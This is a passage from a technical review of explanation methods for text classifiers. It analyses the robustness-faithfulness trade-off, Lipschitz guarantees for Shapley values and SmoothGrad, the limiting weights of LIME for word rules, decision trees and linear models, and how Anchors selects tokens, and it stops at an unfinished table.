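An explainer can satisfy each property trivially. It can achieve inclusion stability by selecting the whole document. It can achieve input robustness by ignoring the model because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, a constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity. For example, an explainer that always highlights the first word of a text returns the same position on every run and after every substitution, but it did worse than Anchors in Dasgupta and colleagues' test of faithfulness.

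The conflict can also affect a sensible explainer. The decision tree described earlier tests for "food" and, failing that, for "about" and "everything" together. The texts "all about food" and "all about everything" differ in one word, and both get the output 1, the first because of "food" alone and the second because of "about" and "everything". Their smallest sufficient sets have no word in common, and the Shapley values change from 1 for "food" to 0.5 each for "about" and "everything". An explainer that gave both texts the same explanation would be wrong about at least one of them.

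Ivankay and colleagues justify their ratio by assuming, following Jacovi and Goldberg, that similar inputs with the same output should have similar explanations. The tree violates this assumption. A high ratio can therefore occur because the model really uses different words in the two texts or because the explainer adds variation of its own, and the ratio alone doesn't show which. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) makes a similar distinction: robustness depends partly on the curvature of the model's function, but some explanations change faster than the function does.

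Measurements on tabular data also show that the more robust explanation method is not always the more faithful one. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, compared LIME and SHAP on neural networks for four datasets. LIME was more robust on all four. They measured faithfulness by how much the predicted probability changed when they perturbed the features that an explanation ranked highest. By this measure, SHAP did better on two datasets, LIME did better on one, and the two methods tied on the fourth.

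*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help to uncover faithful ones, but concedes that the relation may vary with the measure of faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues found some evidence for this when they averaged an attribution over inputs near x. Moderate averaging usually lowered infidelity as well as sensitivity. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports a more mixed result for MeTFA, a method for stabilising attributions. MeTFA slightly lowered faithfulness for some explainers on the usual measures, but clearly raised it on new measures designed to be robust. The proposed reason is that the original explanations overfit non-robust features. That may be right, but a stabilising method has a natural advantage on measures that reward stability.

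Averaging probably helps when the variation is noise, such as a gradient that fluctuates over tiny distances, but it does harm when the variation is real. For example, averaging the Shapley values for "all about food" and "all about everything" gives 0.5 to "food" and 0.25 each to "about" and "everything", which describes neither prediction.

### What a smooth model guarantees

If the model's score changes slowly, the explanations of some explainers must change slowly too. A function f is L-Lipschitz if

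|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

Suppose that f is L-Lipschitz, that an input has d numerical features, and that removing a feature means setting it to 0. Khan and colleagues prove that exact Shapley values then satisfy, for Euclidean distances,

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖.

Setting the same features to 0 in x and x′ cannot move them further apart, so the score of any selection of features differs between the inputs by at most L‖x − x′‖. A Shapley value averages differences between two such scores, so it differs by at most 2L‖x − x′‖. Combining d attributions into one distance multiplies this bound by √d. The same bound holds for explainers that remove one feature at a time. For RISE, which averages the score over random selections that contain the feature, the bound has no factor of 2 because each term uses only one score.

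Khan and colleagues extend this to models that are smooth only most of the time. They assume that the Lipschitz inequality holds with probability at least 1 − α for two random inputs within distance r of each other, and define an explainer's astuteness as

P(‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r).

For Shapley values with λ = 2√d · L, the astuteness is at least 1 − β, where β is the corresponding failure probability on inputs with removed features. Khan and colleagues state that β approaches α if exact zeros are very rare in the data, but rarity does not seem to be enough. A model can be smooth on every complete input and erratic as soon as a feature is 0. Then α is 0, but the attributions are erratic because they use the model's scores on incomplete inputs. The same problem seems to affect explainers that remove one feature at a time, although Khan and colleagues claim that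 these need no extra assumption. The guarantee holds if the model is also smooth on incomplete inputs. For RISE, they prove only the version without exceptions.

In experiments, limiting the Lipschitz constant of a four-layer network during training made all three types of explanation more robust. The measured astuteness always exceeded the predicted lower bound, often by a wide margin. The bound does not cover every explainer. LIME for tabular data usually sorts numbers into bins, so two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge can get completely different explanations, however smooth the model is.

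Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a variant without bins, called C-LIME. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, gives all altered copies equal weight, and fits a linear model by least squares. They compare it with SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over the same kind of noisy copies. With unlimited samples, the two methods return the same attribution for feature i:

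E_i(x) = cov(a_i, f(a)) / σ², where a is a noisy copy of x.

For C-LIME this is the ordinary formula for a regression slope. For SmoothGrad it follows from Stein's lemma, which relates the average gradient under Gaussian noise to this covariance.

Agarwal and colleagues state that if the gradient of f never exceeds G in length, the explanation is Lipschitz with constant G/(2σ). This constant is too small. For f(x) = |x|, G is 1, so the constant would be 0.5/σ, but the smoothed gradient has slope 0.80/σ at 0. The error comes from confusing two measures of distance between probability distributions that differ by a factor of 2, and correcting it gives G/σ. With this correction, the explanation still changes gradually even if f has sharp bends, and the bound still does not grow with the number of features. More noise makes the explanation more robust, but the explanation then describes a wider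 region around x and less of what the model does at x itself.

The theorem applies to the explanation that unlimited samples would give. In practice, run-to-run variation adds to the difference between E(x) and E(x′). The number of samples that guarantees an error of at most ε grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

### What is lost when inputs are words

These theorems are most useful when an input can change by very small amounts. Agarwal and colleagues removed categorical features from their datasets for this reason, and Khan and colleagues tested simulated data, tables and images. In text, however, the smallest edit changes a whole token.

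If each document is a list of ones and zeros marking which words are present, two different documents are at least 1 apart. A probability can change by at most 1, so every classifier is Lipschitz with L = 1. The Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so two explanations are never more than 2√d apart. With L = 1, the bound for Shapley values is at least 2√d, so it adds no information. (Here d need only count words that appear in either document, since a word absent from both has attribution 0.) For 25 distinct words, guaranteeing that deleting one word moves the explanation by at most 0.5 requires L = 0.05. No single deletion may then change the probability by more than five percentage points. A sentiment classifier that relies on words such as "superb" will often fail this condition. The probabilistic version has a further problem, because a TF-IDF list consists mostly of exact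 zeros.

C-LIME and SmoothGrad also need a gradient and Gaussian noise, and neither makes sense for a word. A deep text model first looks up an embedding for each token. Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard note that this step is not differentiable, although the rest of the network is. One can apply the theorem to the embeddings, but the noisy copies then don't correspond to any actual text. Replacing a word also moves the embedding by a fixed distance. The smoothed gradient has length at most G, so two explanations can differ by at most 2G. The corrected bound reaches 2G at a distance of 2σ, so the theorem is uninformative for any replacement that moves the embedding further than that.

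Smoothness with respect to deletion suits text better because it measures how much the class probabilities change when tokens are removed, which doesn't require small steps in the input. Xue and colleagues modify deep models to be smooth in this sense, then use that smoothness to certify incremental and decremental stability.

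## What does LIME return for linear classifiers and decision trees?

For word rules, small trees and linear models, Mardaoui and Garreau calculated the word weights that the linear surrogate in LIME's default text version approaches as the number of altered copies grows. They found that words the classifier uses get large weights and other words get weights near zero. They also found that the size of a weight, and sometimes its sign, depends on a setting for which they know of no principled choice.

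### The algorithm

For a document with d distinct words, LIME repeats four steps 5,000 times:

1. Draw a number s from 1 to d, with every value equally likely.
2. Pick s of the distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of each.
3. Record the copy as a list z, in which z_j is 1 if word j is still present and 0 if it is gone.
4. Query the classifier on the copy and store its output f, usually the probability of a class.

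Each copy gets a weight that depends on its distance from the original. LIME uses the cosine distance between z and a list of ones, which works out as 1 − √(1 − s/d). The weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²)),

where ν is the bandwidth, 0.25 by default. (LIME's code multiplies distances by 100, so the setting appears there as 25.) With this bandwidth, a copy that has lost a fifth of the words has weight 0.91. The weight falls to 0.50 for a copy that has lost half the words, 0.14 for three quarters, and 0.0003 for an empty copy.

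Finally, LIME fits the surrogate β_0 + β_1 z_1 + … + β_d z_d by weighted least squares, with a small penalty on large coefficients, and returns β_1, …, β_d as the explanation. To limit the number of words shown, Ribeiro and colleagues first selected K words with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refitted the surrogate on those words alone. Mardaoui and Garreau omit the word selection from their analysis, as well as the penalty, which has little influence with 5,000 copies.

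Because LIME draws the number of deletions first, words do not survive independently of each other. In a long document, a given word survives in half of the copies, and two given words survive together in a third of them, rather than the quarter that independence would give. More generally, p given words all survive with probability (d − p)/((p + 1)d), which is close to 1/(p + 1).

### What the weights converge to

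Two runs of LIME give slightly different weights, but with more copies the weights settle on a fixed vector β. Mardaoui and Garreau prove this for any classifier with bounded output and give a closed form for β. Write α_p for the average of π · z_1 ⋯ z_p, which is the same for any p words, and E for an average over LIME's copies. Then

β_j = (1/c) · (σ_1 E[πf] + σ_2 E[π z_j f] + σ_3 Σ_{k≠j} E[π z_k f]),

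with

c = (d − 1)α_0α_2 − dα_1² + α_0α_1,
σ_1 = −α_1,
σ_3 = (α_1² − α_0α_2)/(α_1 − α_2),
σ_2 = σ_3 + c/(α_1 − α_2).

The formula becomes much simpler if one compares two words, because most terms cancel:

β_j − β_k = (E[π z_j f] − E[π z_k f]) / (α_1 − α_2).

Word j therefore ranks above word k exactly when the classifier's weighted output is higher on copies that keep j than on copies that keep k. For a long document and a very large bandwidth, where all copies count equally, the weight itself is approximately

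β_j ≈ 3 · (average f when word j is kept − the mean of such averages over all words).

The closed form is linear in f. If a model is the sum of two others, its LIME weights are the sum of theirs, so LIME satisfies the linearity axiom apart from sampling noise. This is useful because one can write a decision tree as a sum of simple word rules and explain each rule separately. (Nothing in the formula requires a simple classifier, and later work has evaluated it for a one-layer attention model.)

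### Word rules

Consider a rule that outputs 1 if p given words are all present and 0 otherwise. For a word in the rule, E[π z_j f] equals α_p, since the rule already requires that word. For any other word it equals α_{p+1}, since one more word has to survive. The gap between the two weights is therefore

(α_p − α_{p+1}) / (α_1 − α_2).

With a very large bandwidth, this is exactly 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)) for a document of any length. The default bandwidth gives somewhat larger gaps:

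| Words in the rule | Gap, very large bandwidth | Gap, default bandwidth, 35 distinct words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The gap between the coefficients of a word in the rule and a word the rule ignores is always positive, so in the limit LIME ranks every word of the rule above every other word. But the gap shrinks as the rule gets longer. With a very large bandwidth, it is only 0.045 for a ten-word rule.

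The paper has two small errors here. It gives the gap as (σ_2 + σ_3)(α_p − α_{p+1})/c, but subtracting its two expressions gives σ_2 − σ_3 in place of σ_2 + σ_3, and σ_2 − σ_3 equals c/(α_1 − α_2). The difference is negligible for long documents, so the paper's conclusions stand. The paper also says that LIME returns exactly 1 for the rule's word and 0 for the others when p = 0. It must mean p = 1, because a rule with no words is a constant and gives every word weight 0. For p = 1 the result holds at every bandwidth, because a one-word rule is a linear function of z.

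For longer rules, the ignored words do not get exactly 0. Mardaoui and Garreau say that they could not prove that these words get 0, and a short text is a counterexample. Take the text "very good food" and the rule that requires "very" and "good". At the default bandwidth, LIME's weights converge to 0.59 for "very", 0.59 for "good" and −0.18 for "food". Most of the total weight falls on copies that keep two of the three words, and any such copy that keeps "food" is missing "very" or "good". The presence of "food" is therefore evidence against a positive output. LIME for text violates the dummy axiom because it gives a nonzero weight to a word that the classifier never reads.

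The violation shrinks quickly as the document gets longer. For a two-word rule and a very large bandwidth, an ignored word in a document with d distinct words gets a weight of −1/(d(d − 1)), which is −0.17 for three distinct words but only −0.0008 for 35. The violation does not occur in LIME's version for tables of numbers, which alters each feature independently. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that this version gives unused features a weight of exactly 0 in the limit.

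### The tree

Mardaoui and Garreau apply their result to the tree that outputs 1 if "food" occurs, or if "about" and "everything" both occur. Multiplying out its formula gives

z_1 + z_2z_3 − z_1z_2z_3,

which is a one-word rule plus a two-word rule minus a three-word rule. By linearity, for a long review that contains all three words and a very large bandwidth, the weights are

- "food": 1 − 0.3 = 0.7
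- "about": 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2
- "everything": 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2

and nearly 0 for every other word. At the default bandwidth and with 35 distinct words, they are 0.56, 0.20 and 0.20.

LIME thus finds all three words, whereas deleting one word at a time finds none. LIME succeeds because it also queries copies without "food", where the other two words matter. Its weights are close to the tree's Shapley values of 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

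By the same calculation, the fitted linear model explains only about 81% of the variance in the tree's output over the copies when the bandwidth is very large, and it predicts 1.13 instead of 1 for the original review. No linear function of word presence could match the tree on all copies. The explanation names the right words and puts "food" first, but someone who saw only the coefficients 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 could not tell that "about" has no effect without "everything".

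Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a restaurant review of 35 distinct words, and the weights clustered around the predicted values. They also tried a larger model that adds 1 to the tree's output if "bad" occurs and another 1 if "bad" and "character" both occur. "Bad" got a greater weight because it appears in two terms. With a very large bandwidth, the formula gives 1.5 for "bad" and 0.5 for "character".

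### Linear classifiers

The result is simplest when the classifier is linear and uses plain counts or plain TF-IDF. LIME always deletes all occurrences of a word together, so the score of a copy is an exact linear function of z. For the review (good, good, good, superb, slow), it is

−0.5 + 3z_good + 2z_superb − z_slow.

A linear regression fits these scores exactly, so without a penalty LIME returns exactly 3, 2 and −1 at any bandwidth. The default penalty changes these values by at most about 1%. Each weight is a word's total over all its occurrences, so "good" ranks above "superb" even though a single occurrence of "superb" counts for more.

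This result can stop being exact when LIME selects only some of the words. If the user asks for two words and LIME refits the model on "good" and "superb" alone, their weights become 3.6 and 2.6 at the default bandwidth. In a document of three distinct words, a copy that keeps both of these is always missing "slow", so the refitted model attributes the effect of its absence to them.

LIME also usually explains the probability rather than the score. If the same classifier is a logistic regression, the probability flattens out near 1 and is no longer linear in z, so a theorem about linear models does not directly apply. The weights at the default bandwidth then converge to 0.38, 0.20 and −0.08. Their signs and order stay the same, but "good" now has nearly twice the weight of "superb", although it contributes only one and a half times as much to the score.

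With normalised TF-IDF, the score is no longer linear in z. For this case, Mardaoui and Garreau derive the approximation

β_j ≈ 1.36 · λ_j · φ_j,

where λ_j is the classifier's coefficient and φ_j is the word's normalised entry in the original document. They assume an infinite bandwidth, many distinct words, and no word that dominates the length of the TF-IDF list. The factor exceeds 1 because deleting other words raises the entries of the words that remain.

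The factor 1.36 comes from one more simplification. When a copy loses a share H of the squared length of the TF-IDF list, each remaining entry grows by the factor 1/√(1 − H). Mardaoui and Garreau replace the average of this factor by its value at the average H, which they note gives too small a result. Without this shortcut, and under the same assumptions, the factor is 3 · 4/3 − 2 · 6/5 = 1.6. At the default bandwidth, which gives more weight to copies with few deletions, it is about 1.31. The errors from assuming infinite bandwidth and from using the average H therefore nearly cancel, which explains why the formula fits experiments at the default bandwidth so well, a 
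fit that Mardaoui and Garreau call surprising.

The formula also omits a term that matters when most words push in the same direction. With an infinite bandwidth and many words, the weight of word j is closer to

1.6 · λ_jφ_j − 0.8 · (the average of λ_kφ_k over all words in the document).

The paper treats the influence of each other word as an error of order 1/d, but a linear model adds up d such errors. In the extreme case where all words in a document have the same entry and the same coefficient, the factor is 0.8 rather than 1.6. A word with coefficient 0 gets a slightly negative weight in a document that is otherwise positive. The experiments were unlikely to reveal this because their coefficients came from a Gaussian distribution, and if it was centred on zero, the positive and negative contributions would have largely cancelled. In an ordinary review, with a few strong words and many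 neutral ones, the average contribution is small and the ranking of the strong words is unaffected.

### How many copies does the guarantee require?

All these values are limits, so they are informative about an actual run only if 5,000 copies come close to the limit. Suppose that f never exceeds M in size. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's weights are within ε of β with probability at least 1 − η if the number of copies is at least

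2⁹ · 70⁴ · M² · d⁹ · exp(10/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε²

For a probability, M is 1. At the default bandwidth, exp(10/ν²) is e¹⁶⁰, or about 3 · 10⁶⁹. For a review of 35 distinct words, the theorem requires about 10⁹⁶ copies to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, and about 10²⁷ even with an infinite bandwidth. It therefore guarantees nothing about a run with 5,000 copies.

The requirement is this large because the proof uses very cautious estimates. The closed form divides by the constant c, so the proof needs to show that c is not too close to 0. Its lower bound at the default bandwidth is about 3 · 10⁻¹⁶, while the actual value for 35 distinct words is about 0.33. Mardaoui and Garreau themselves suspect that the dependence on d is too pessimistic. (One lemma is stated only for bandwidths of at least 1.66, far above the default, but its printed proof does not seem to need the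 restriction.)

The practical evidence for the formulas is much stronger. For the tree with equally weighted copies, the usual large-sample formula for regression gives a standard error of roughly 0.01 at 5,000 copies, which is small beside weights of 0.7 and 0.2. In the experiments, the theoretical values for the tree matched the runs at 5,000 copies, and more closely at 8,000. With 50 copies, the weights varied widely from run to run. For linear models, the match was as good for a review with 52 distinct words as for one with 29, although the bound suggests it would worsen for longer documents. These experiments support the formulas for restaurant reviews of moderate length, but other documents and models still need a usable bound.

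### The bandwidth

The bandwidth determines how much weight LIME gives to copies that have lost many words. As it shrinks towards 0, only copies with a single deletion keep appreciable weight, and LIME becomes the procedure that deletes one word at a time. For the tree, the gaps of the one-word, two-word and three-word rules all approach 1, so the terms cancel and the weights of "food", "about" and "everything" approach those of the ignored words. At a bandwidth of 0.05 and with 29 distinct words, "food" still gets a weight of roughly 0.16 and the other two words 0.08.

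The gap formula implies that the order of the words in this tree is the same at every bandwidth, which is consistent with the experiments at 0.05 and 0.35. For linear models with normalised TF-IDF, a small bandwidth brings the factor closer to 1. The factor is about 1.07 at a bandwidth of 0.05, which is probably the main reason the prediction of 1.36 was too high in the paper's experiment at that bandwidth.

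For other models, the bandwidth can change the sign of a weight. In one example from Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" has a negative weight at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive weight above 0.2. The default bandwidth, 0.25, is close to where the sign changes.

A small invented model shows how this happens. Suppose that "funny" adds 3 to the score, but that "funny" and "unintentionally" together subtract 4:

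f = 3z_funny − 4z_funny z_unintentionally.

In a review that contains both "unintentionally" and "funny", deleting "funny" raises the score from −1 to 0. By linearity, LIME's weight for "funny" in a long review is 3 minus 4 times the gap of a two-word rule. With a very large bandwidth, the weight is 3 − 4 · 0.5 = 1. At the default bandwidth, with 35 distinct words, it is 3 − 4 · 0.642 = 0.43. As the bandwidth approaches 0, the weight approaches −1. In the default explanation, "funny" therefore appears as evidence for a positive prediction, although it lowers this review's score. The weight is a correct average over the copies, many of which have lost "unintentionally", but it is misleading about the word's role in the review as written.

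### Related faults on tabular data

The first theoretical analyses of LIME covered its version for tabular data, where each input is a row of numbers. This version divides each feature's range into bins, four by default, and generates altered rows by choosing bins at random. It then fits a linear model to indicators of whether each feature is still in its original bin.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a simplified variant of LIME. They proved that, for a linear model, each weight it returns is proportional to the model's coefficient for that feature, but that the factor differs between features and depends on the bandwidth. For the model 10x_1 − 10x_2, the weights at one input were about 11.4 and −4.1 with a bandwidth of 1. With a bandwidth of 0.53, the second weight vanished, although both features matter equally to the model. They also showed that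 the fitted model's prediction at the original input generally has an error that more samples do not remove.

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg found that, for linear models, the default version's weights no longer depend on the bandwidth but do depend on the number of bins. Each weight is the model's coefficient times the difference between the feature's mean in its own bin and the average of its means in the other bins. If a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10 and its value is slightly above 0, four bins give a difference of 2.5 − (−0.83) = 3.3. With five bins, the value lies in the middle bin and the difference is 0, so the feature's weight is 0 whatever its coefficient. LIME for text does not bin word presence, so it has no direct equivalent of this fault.

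For non-linear models, the sign of a weight in the default version can also change with the bandwidth, as Garreau and von Luxburg found for a model trained on wine data. They also proved that the default version produces artefacts for decision trees and other models that divide the inputs into rectangles and give each rectangle a constant output. For example, if a tree with two features outputs a high value in one small rectangle and a low value everywhere else, an input can be far from the rectangle but in the same bin on the first feature. LIME then gives that feature a large positive weight, although the model is flat around the input. This happens because LIME measures distance only by how many features have left their original bins, so a rectangle that differs in one feature counts as close, however far away it is. Garreau and von Luxburg expect the problem to be less visible with many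 features, because such alignments are then rarer.

The weights of 0.2 for "about" and "everything" also come from distant copies. Deleting either word alone from the full review does not change the tree's output, and their weights come entirely from copies that have lost "food". These copies are useful because they reveal a part of the rule that single deletions would miss, whereas for "funny" and "unintentionally" the distant copies produce weights with the wrong sign for this review.

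## What does Anchors return for word rules and linear classifiers?

Anchors looks for the shortest set of tokens, called the anchor, with precision at least 0.95. Lopardo and colleagues worked out which tokens the anchor contains when the classifier is a word rule or a linear model. For a linear model, the tokens that add most to the score enter the anchor first. For a word rule, the anchor can omit a required word if the document repeats that word often enough. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that researchers still widely use Anchors as a baseline for attribution methods.

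### Sampling

To estimate the precision of a set A, the software makes n copies of the document. For each token outside A, it draws a number from the binomial distribution with n trials and probability 1/2, and masks the token in that many randomly chosen copies. Lopardo and colleagues prove that this amounts to flipping a fair coin for every such token in every copy. The number of times word j occurs in a copy is therefore

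M_j = a_j + Bin(m_j − a_j, 1/2),

where m_j is the word's multiplicity, a_j is the number of its occurrences in A, and Bin(m, 1/2) is the number of heads in m coin flips.

On the five-token review (good, good, good, superb, slow), the anchor is "superb", which has precision 1. A single "good" has precision 15/16, just below the threshold, and "slow" has precision 0.75.

The original method in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) altered documents differently, replacing a missing word with a random word of the same part of speech and favouring words of similar meaning. The released software does not offer this option. The precision condition can be stated for any distribution of altered documents, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) calls a set that meets it a local δ-sufficient reason, where δ is the threshold.

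### The search and the exhaustive version

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted the anchor with the largest coverage, the one that applies to the most inputs. The anchor {great, not, bad, fine} from the restaurant review has a coverage of 0.12, because 12% of the reviews in the corpus contain all four words. Coverage takes time to compute and requires a corpus, so the default software minimises the number of tokens instead. Shorter anchors tend to have larger coverage.

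A document of 50 tokens has about 10^15 subsets, far too many to test, so the search begins with the empty set and adds one token per round. In the original paper, it keeps the ten best candidates from each round and stops sampling a candidate once the precision is above or below 0.95 with high confidence. The KL-LUCB algorithm sets how many copies to draw for each candidate and draws more for those whose ranking is still uncertain. With the paper's settings, the candidates kept may have a precision up to 0.1 below that of the best ones. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the search by reusing old rules, describes a simpler version that extends only the most precise candidate in each round.

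Lopardo and colleagues analyse an exhaustive version instead:

1. Keep every non-empty set of tokens with precision at least 0.95.
2. Among these, keep the shortest.
3. Among the shortest, keep those with the highest precision, and choose at random if several remain.

The software has no equivalent of the last step, so it may return any short set that passes the threshold. Lopardo and colleagues compared the software's anchors with those from the exhaustive version, run with estimated precisions. The average Jaccard similarity was 1.00 for a word rule and a decision tree. For logistic regression, it was 0.90 on restaurant reviews, which average 11 words, and 0.71 on longer Yelp reviews. The comparison took about half an hour on the restaurant reviews and more than 24 hours on the Yelp ones.

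### Stability and the number of samples

The exhaustive version uses exact precisions, but any real program has to estimate them. At the threshold 0.95, a stability theorem by Lopardo and colleagues assumes that the anchor has precision at least 0.9875 and that every other set of the same length that passes the threshold has precision at most 0.9625. Then, if every estimate is within δ of the exact value, for some δ below 0.0125, the exhaustive version returns the same anchor from the estimates as from the exact values. The threshold for the estimates has to be raised to 0.95 + δ, because otherwise a shorter set with precision just under 0.95 could pass by mistake.

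For a document with b tokens and n copies per candidate set, Lopardo and colleagues show that all estimates are within δ of the truth with probability at least

1 − 2^(b+1) · exp(−2nδ²).

With 50 tokens, an accuracy of 0.0125 and a 5% chance of failure, n has to be about 123,000. The exhaustive version would need that many copies for each of its 10^15 sets. If it considers only sets of at most five tokens, it still needs about 59,000 copies for each of 2.4 million sets. The theorem therefore justifies studying exact precisions but guarantees nothing about an ordinary run. KL-LUCB needs far fewer copies because it does not have to estimate every precision accurately.

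### Ignored words

Lopardo and colleagues prove that the exhaustive version of Anchors never includes a word in an anchor if the classifier does not use that word. Removing the word from a set would shorten the set without changing its precision, so the original set was not the shortest.

The argument has a gap when the anchor consists of the ignored word alone, because removing it leaves the empty set, which the definition excludes. Suppose the intercept in the five-token review were 1.5 instead of −0.5. The score would then stay positive under any deletion, so every one-token anchor would have precision 1 and the exhaustive version would pick one at random. If the review also contained a word with coefficient 0, the exhaustive version could pick that word. The theorem holds whenever the empty set has precision below 0.95, as in the original review.

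The software violates the property more often. Lopardo and colleagues gave a logistic model a coefficient of 0 for the word "indie" and ran the software 100 times on one document. "Indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors, although it did not appear often overall. They attribute this to the search. Sampling error may also contribute, because an ignored word can by chance have a slightly higher estimated precision than a useful one. They note that the exhaustive version also loses the property when it uses estimates.

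### The vanishing word

Under the rule that requires both "very" and "good", the anchor for "Food is very good!" is {very, good}. If one keeps only "good", a copy stays positive as long as at least one "very" survives the masking. With m occurrences of "very", the precision of {good} is therefore

1 − 2^(−m).

Four occurrences of "very" give 0.9375, which is too low, so the anchor still contains both words. Five give 0.969, so "good" alone passes and replaces the two-word anchor because it is shorter. In 100 runs on a review with four occurrences and 100 on a review with five, the software usually returned the predicted anchor. Some variation is unsurprising because both values are close to the threshold, so an estimate can easily fall on the wrong side.

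The position of the jump depends only on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.95, "very" would disappear at the fourth occurrence, and with 0.99 at the seventh.

For a rule with k required words, the precision of a set is the product of 1 − 2^(−m_j) over the required words it omits. Anchors drops the most repeated words first and continues as long as the product stays above 0.95. It can drop two words that occur five and six times (0.954), but not two that occur five times each (0.938). One word always remains because an anchor cannot be empty. (The proposition as printed has 2^(−ℓ) where the proof has 2^(−m_ℓ). Under the printed formula, no word could ever be dropped.) Lopardo and colleagues also tested longer rules, such as one that requires "haircut", "daughter" and "better", and again the words that occurred many times disappeared.

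Whether {good} is a faithful explanation depends on the definition. Ribeiro and colleagues write that anchors are faithful "by construction", and {good} is faithful in the sense of precision, since 96.9% of the masked copies that keep "good" remain positive. But {good} is not a sufficient set, because deleting all five occurrences of "very" changes the class. It also does not recover the known rule.

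A more practical problem is that people may apply the anchor to other reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues present anchors as a way to predict what a model will do on new inputs, and they tested this with simulated users on tabular data. In those tests, the altered inputs took their remaining values from real rows of a validation set, and the anchors had an average precision between 93% and 99.7% on separate test data. For text, the default software measures precision only on masked copies of a single document. The precision here is 0.969 because nearly every masked copy of this review still contains a "very". That figure is not evidence about reviews that contain "good" but not "very", which the rule classifies as negative.

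This happens because Anchors masks each occurrence of a word independently, with probability 1/2. If it masked all occurrences of a word together, as LIME does, "very" would remain in half of the copies no matter how often the review repeated it, and the anchor would always be {very, good}. With a higher threshold, the effect still appears, but only after more repetitions. The fault is in the perturbation distribution, so a better search would not remove it.

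Repetition does no harm when one word is enough for the prediction. Lopardo and colleagues consider a small tree that outputs 1 if a document contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a document with all three words, they prove that the anchor is {good} at every multiplicity, because no other word has precision 1 by itself. Similarly, the anchor for "food" or ("about" and "everything") is {food} when all three words occur. The anchor is sufficient in both cases, but it does not show that the other two words together would also have been enough.

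### Linear classifiers

With plain TF-IDF, the score of a masked copy is λ_0 + Σ_j λ_j v_j M_j. Apart from a constant, this is a sum of independent coin flips with different weights, so in a long document it roughly follows a normal distribution. Lopardo and colleagues use this to approximate the precision:

precision(A) ≈ Φ(μ/s), where
μ = λ_0 + ½ Σ_j λ_j v_j (m_j + a_j),
s² = ¼ Σ_j λ_j² v_j² (m_j − a_j).

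Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the score over the copies, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Adding one token of word j to A raises μ by λ_j v_j / 2, because the token now counts every time instead of half the time. It also lowers s² by (λ_j v_j)² / 4. For a word with a positive coefficient, both changes raise the precision, and both are larger when λ_j v_j is larger. Neither depends on how many other times the word occurs. Tokens therefore enter in order of λ_j v_j, the coefficient times the inverse document frequency, and a word's multiplicity only limits how many of its tokens can enter. Lopardo and colleagues prove this for the approximate precision, provided that the intercept is greater than minus half the document's score. Words with negative coefficients never enter.

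A word rule checks only whether a word is present, so one surviving "very" has the same effect as five. Extra occurrences therefore make masking less likely to remove the word entirely. In a linear model, each occurrence adds its own amount to the score, so losing any one of them changes the score.

The published guarantee for the approximation is weak. For sets that contain at most half of the document's tokens, the error is at most

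7.15 · (R_λ · R_m)^(3/2) / √d,

where d is the number of distinct words, R_λ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest value of λ_j² v_j², and R_m is the ratio of the largest to the smallest multiplicity. Even if both ratios are 1, the bound exceeds 1 for documents with 51 or fewer distinct words, and an error in a probability can never exceed 1. To reach the accuracy of 0.0125 that the stability theorem requires, a document would need about 327,000 distinct words. If the strongest word has ten times the effect of the weakest, the bound is a thousand times larger still.

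The published error bound, about 172 for the five-token review, is so large partly because the proof uses rough estimates. When all words have equal effects and occur once, the underlying Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error at about 0.56/√d for short anchors, or roughly 0.1 for 35 distinct words. The real error is often much smaller. For the five-token review, the approximation gives 0.935 for one "good", 0.994 for "superb" and 0.775 for "slow", while the exact values are 0.9375, 1 and 0.75. Lopardo and colleagues also found a very close fit in simulations, even for few distinct words, except when the anchor covered more than half of the document.

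The ordering does not need the approximation. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) prove that for a linear model with on/off features, if the features outside a set are on with probability 1/2, no set of k features has higher precision than the k features that most strongly support the prediction. This setting matches Anchors' sampling with plain TF-IDF exactly when each token is treated as a feature with weight λ_j v_j. The result has no error term and no condition on the intercept. They also show that precision never falls as tokens are added from strongest to weakest support, so one can find an anchor of minimal length by adding tokens in that order until the precision reaches 0.95.

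An anchor found this way can be much shorter than any sufficient set. In an example from Subercaseaux and colleagues, one feature has weight 1,000 and 999 others have weight 1. All features are on, and the prediction is positive if the total weight of the features that are on is at least 1,250. The heavy feature alone has a precision above 0.999999, because about half of the others are on in a random copy, which brings the total to about 1,500. A sufficient set needs 250 more features.

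Normalising TF-IDF makes no difference if the intercept is 0, because dividing the score by a positive length cannot change its sign. If the intercept is not 0, normalising can change the predicted class, since the length varies from copy to copy. Lopardo and colleagues derive a similar normal approximation for that case and conjecture that the ordering still holds for a range of intercepts.

### Confident predictions

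Both results on the ordering allow ties. Changing the intercept in the five-token review example shows when ties occur. The probabilities come from a logistic regression.

| Intercept | Score | Probability | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
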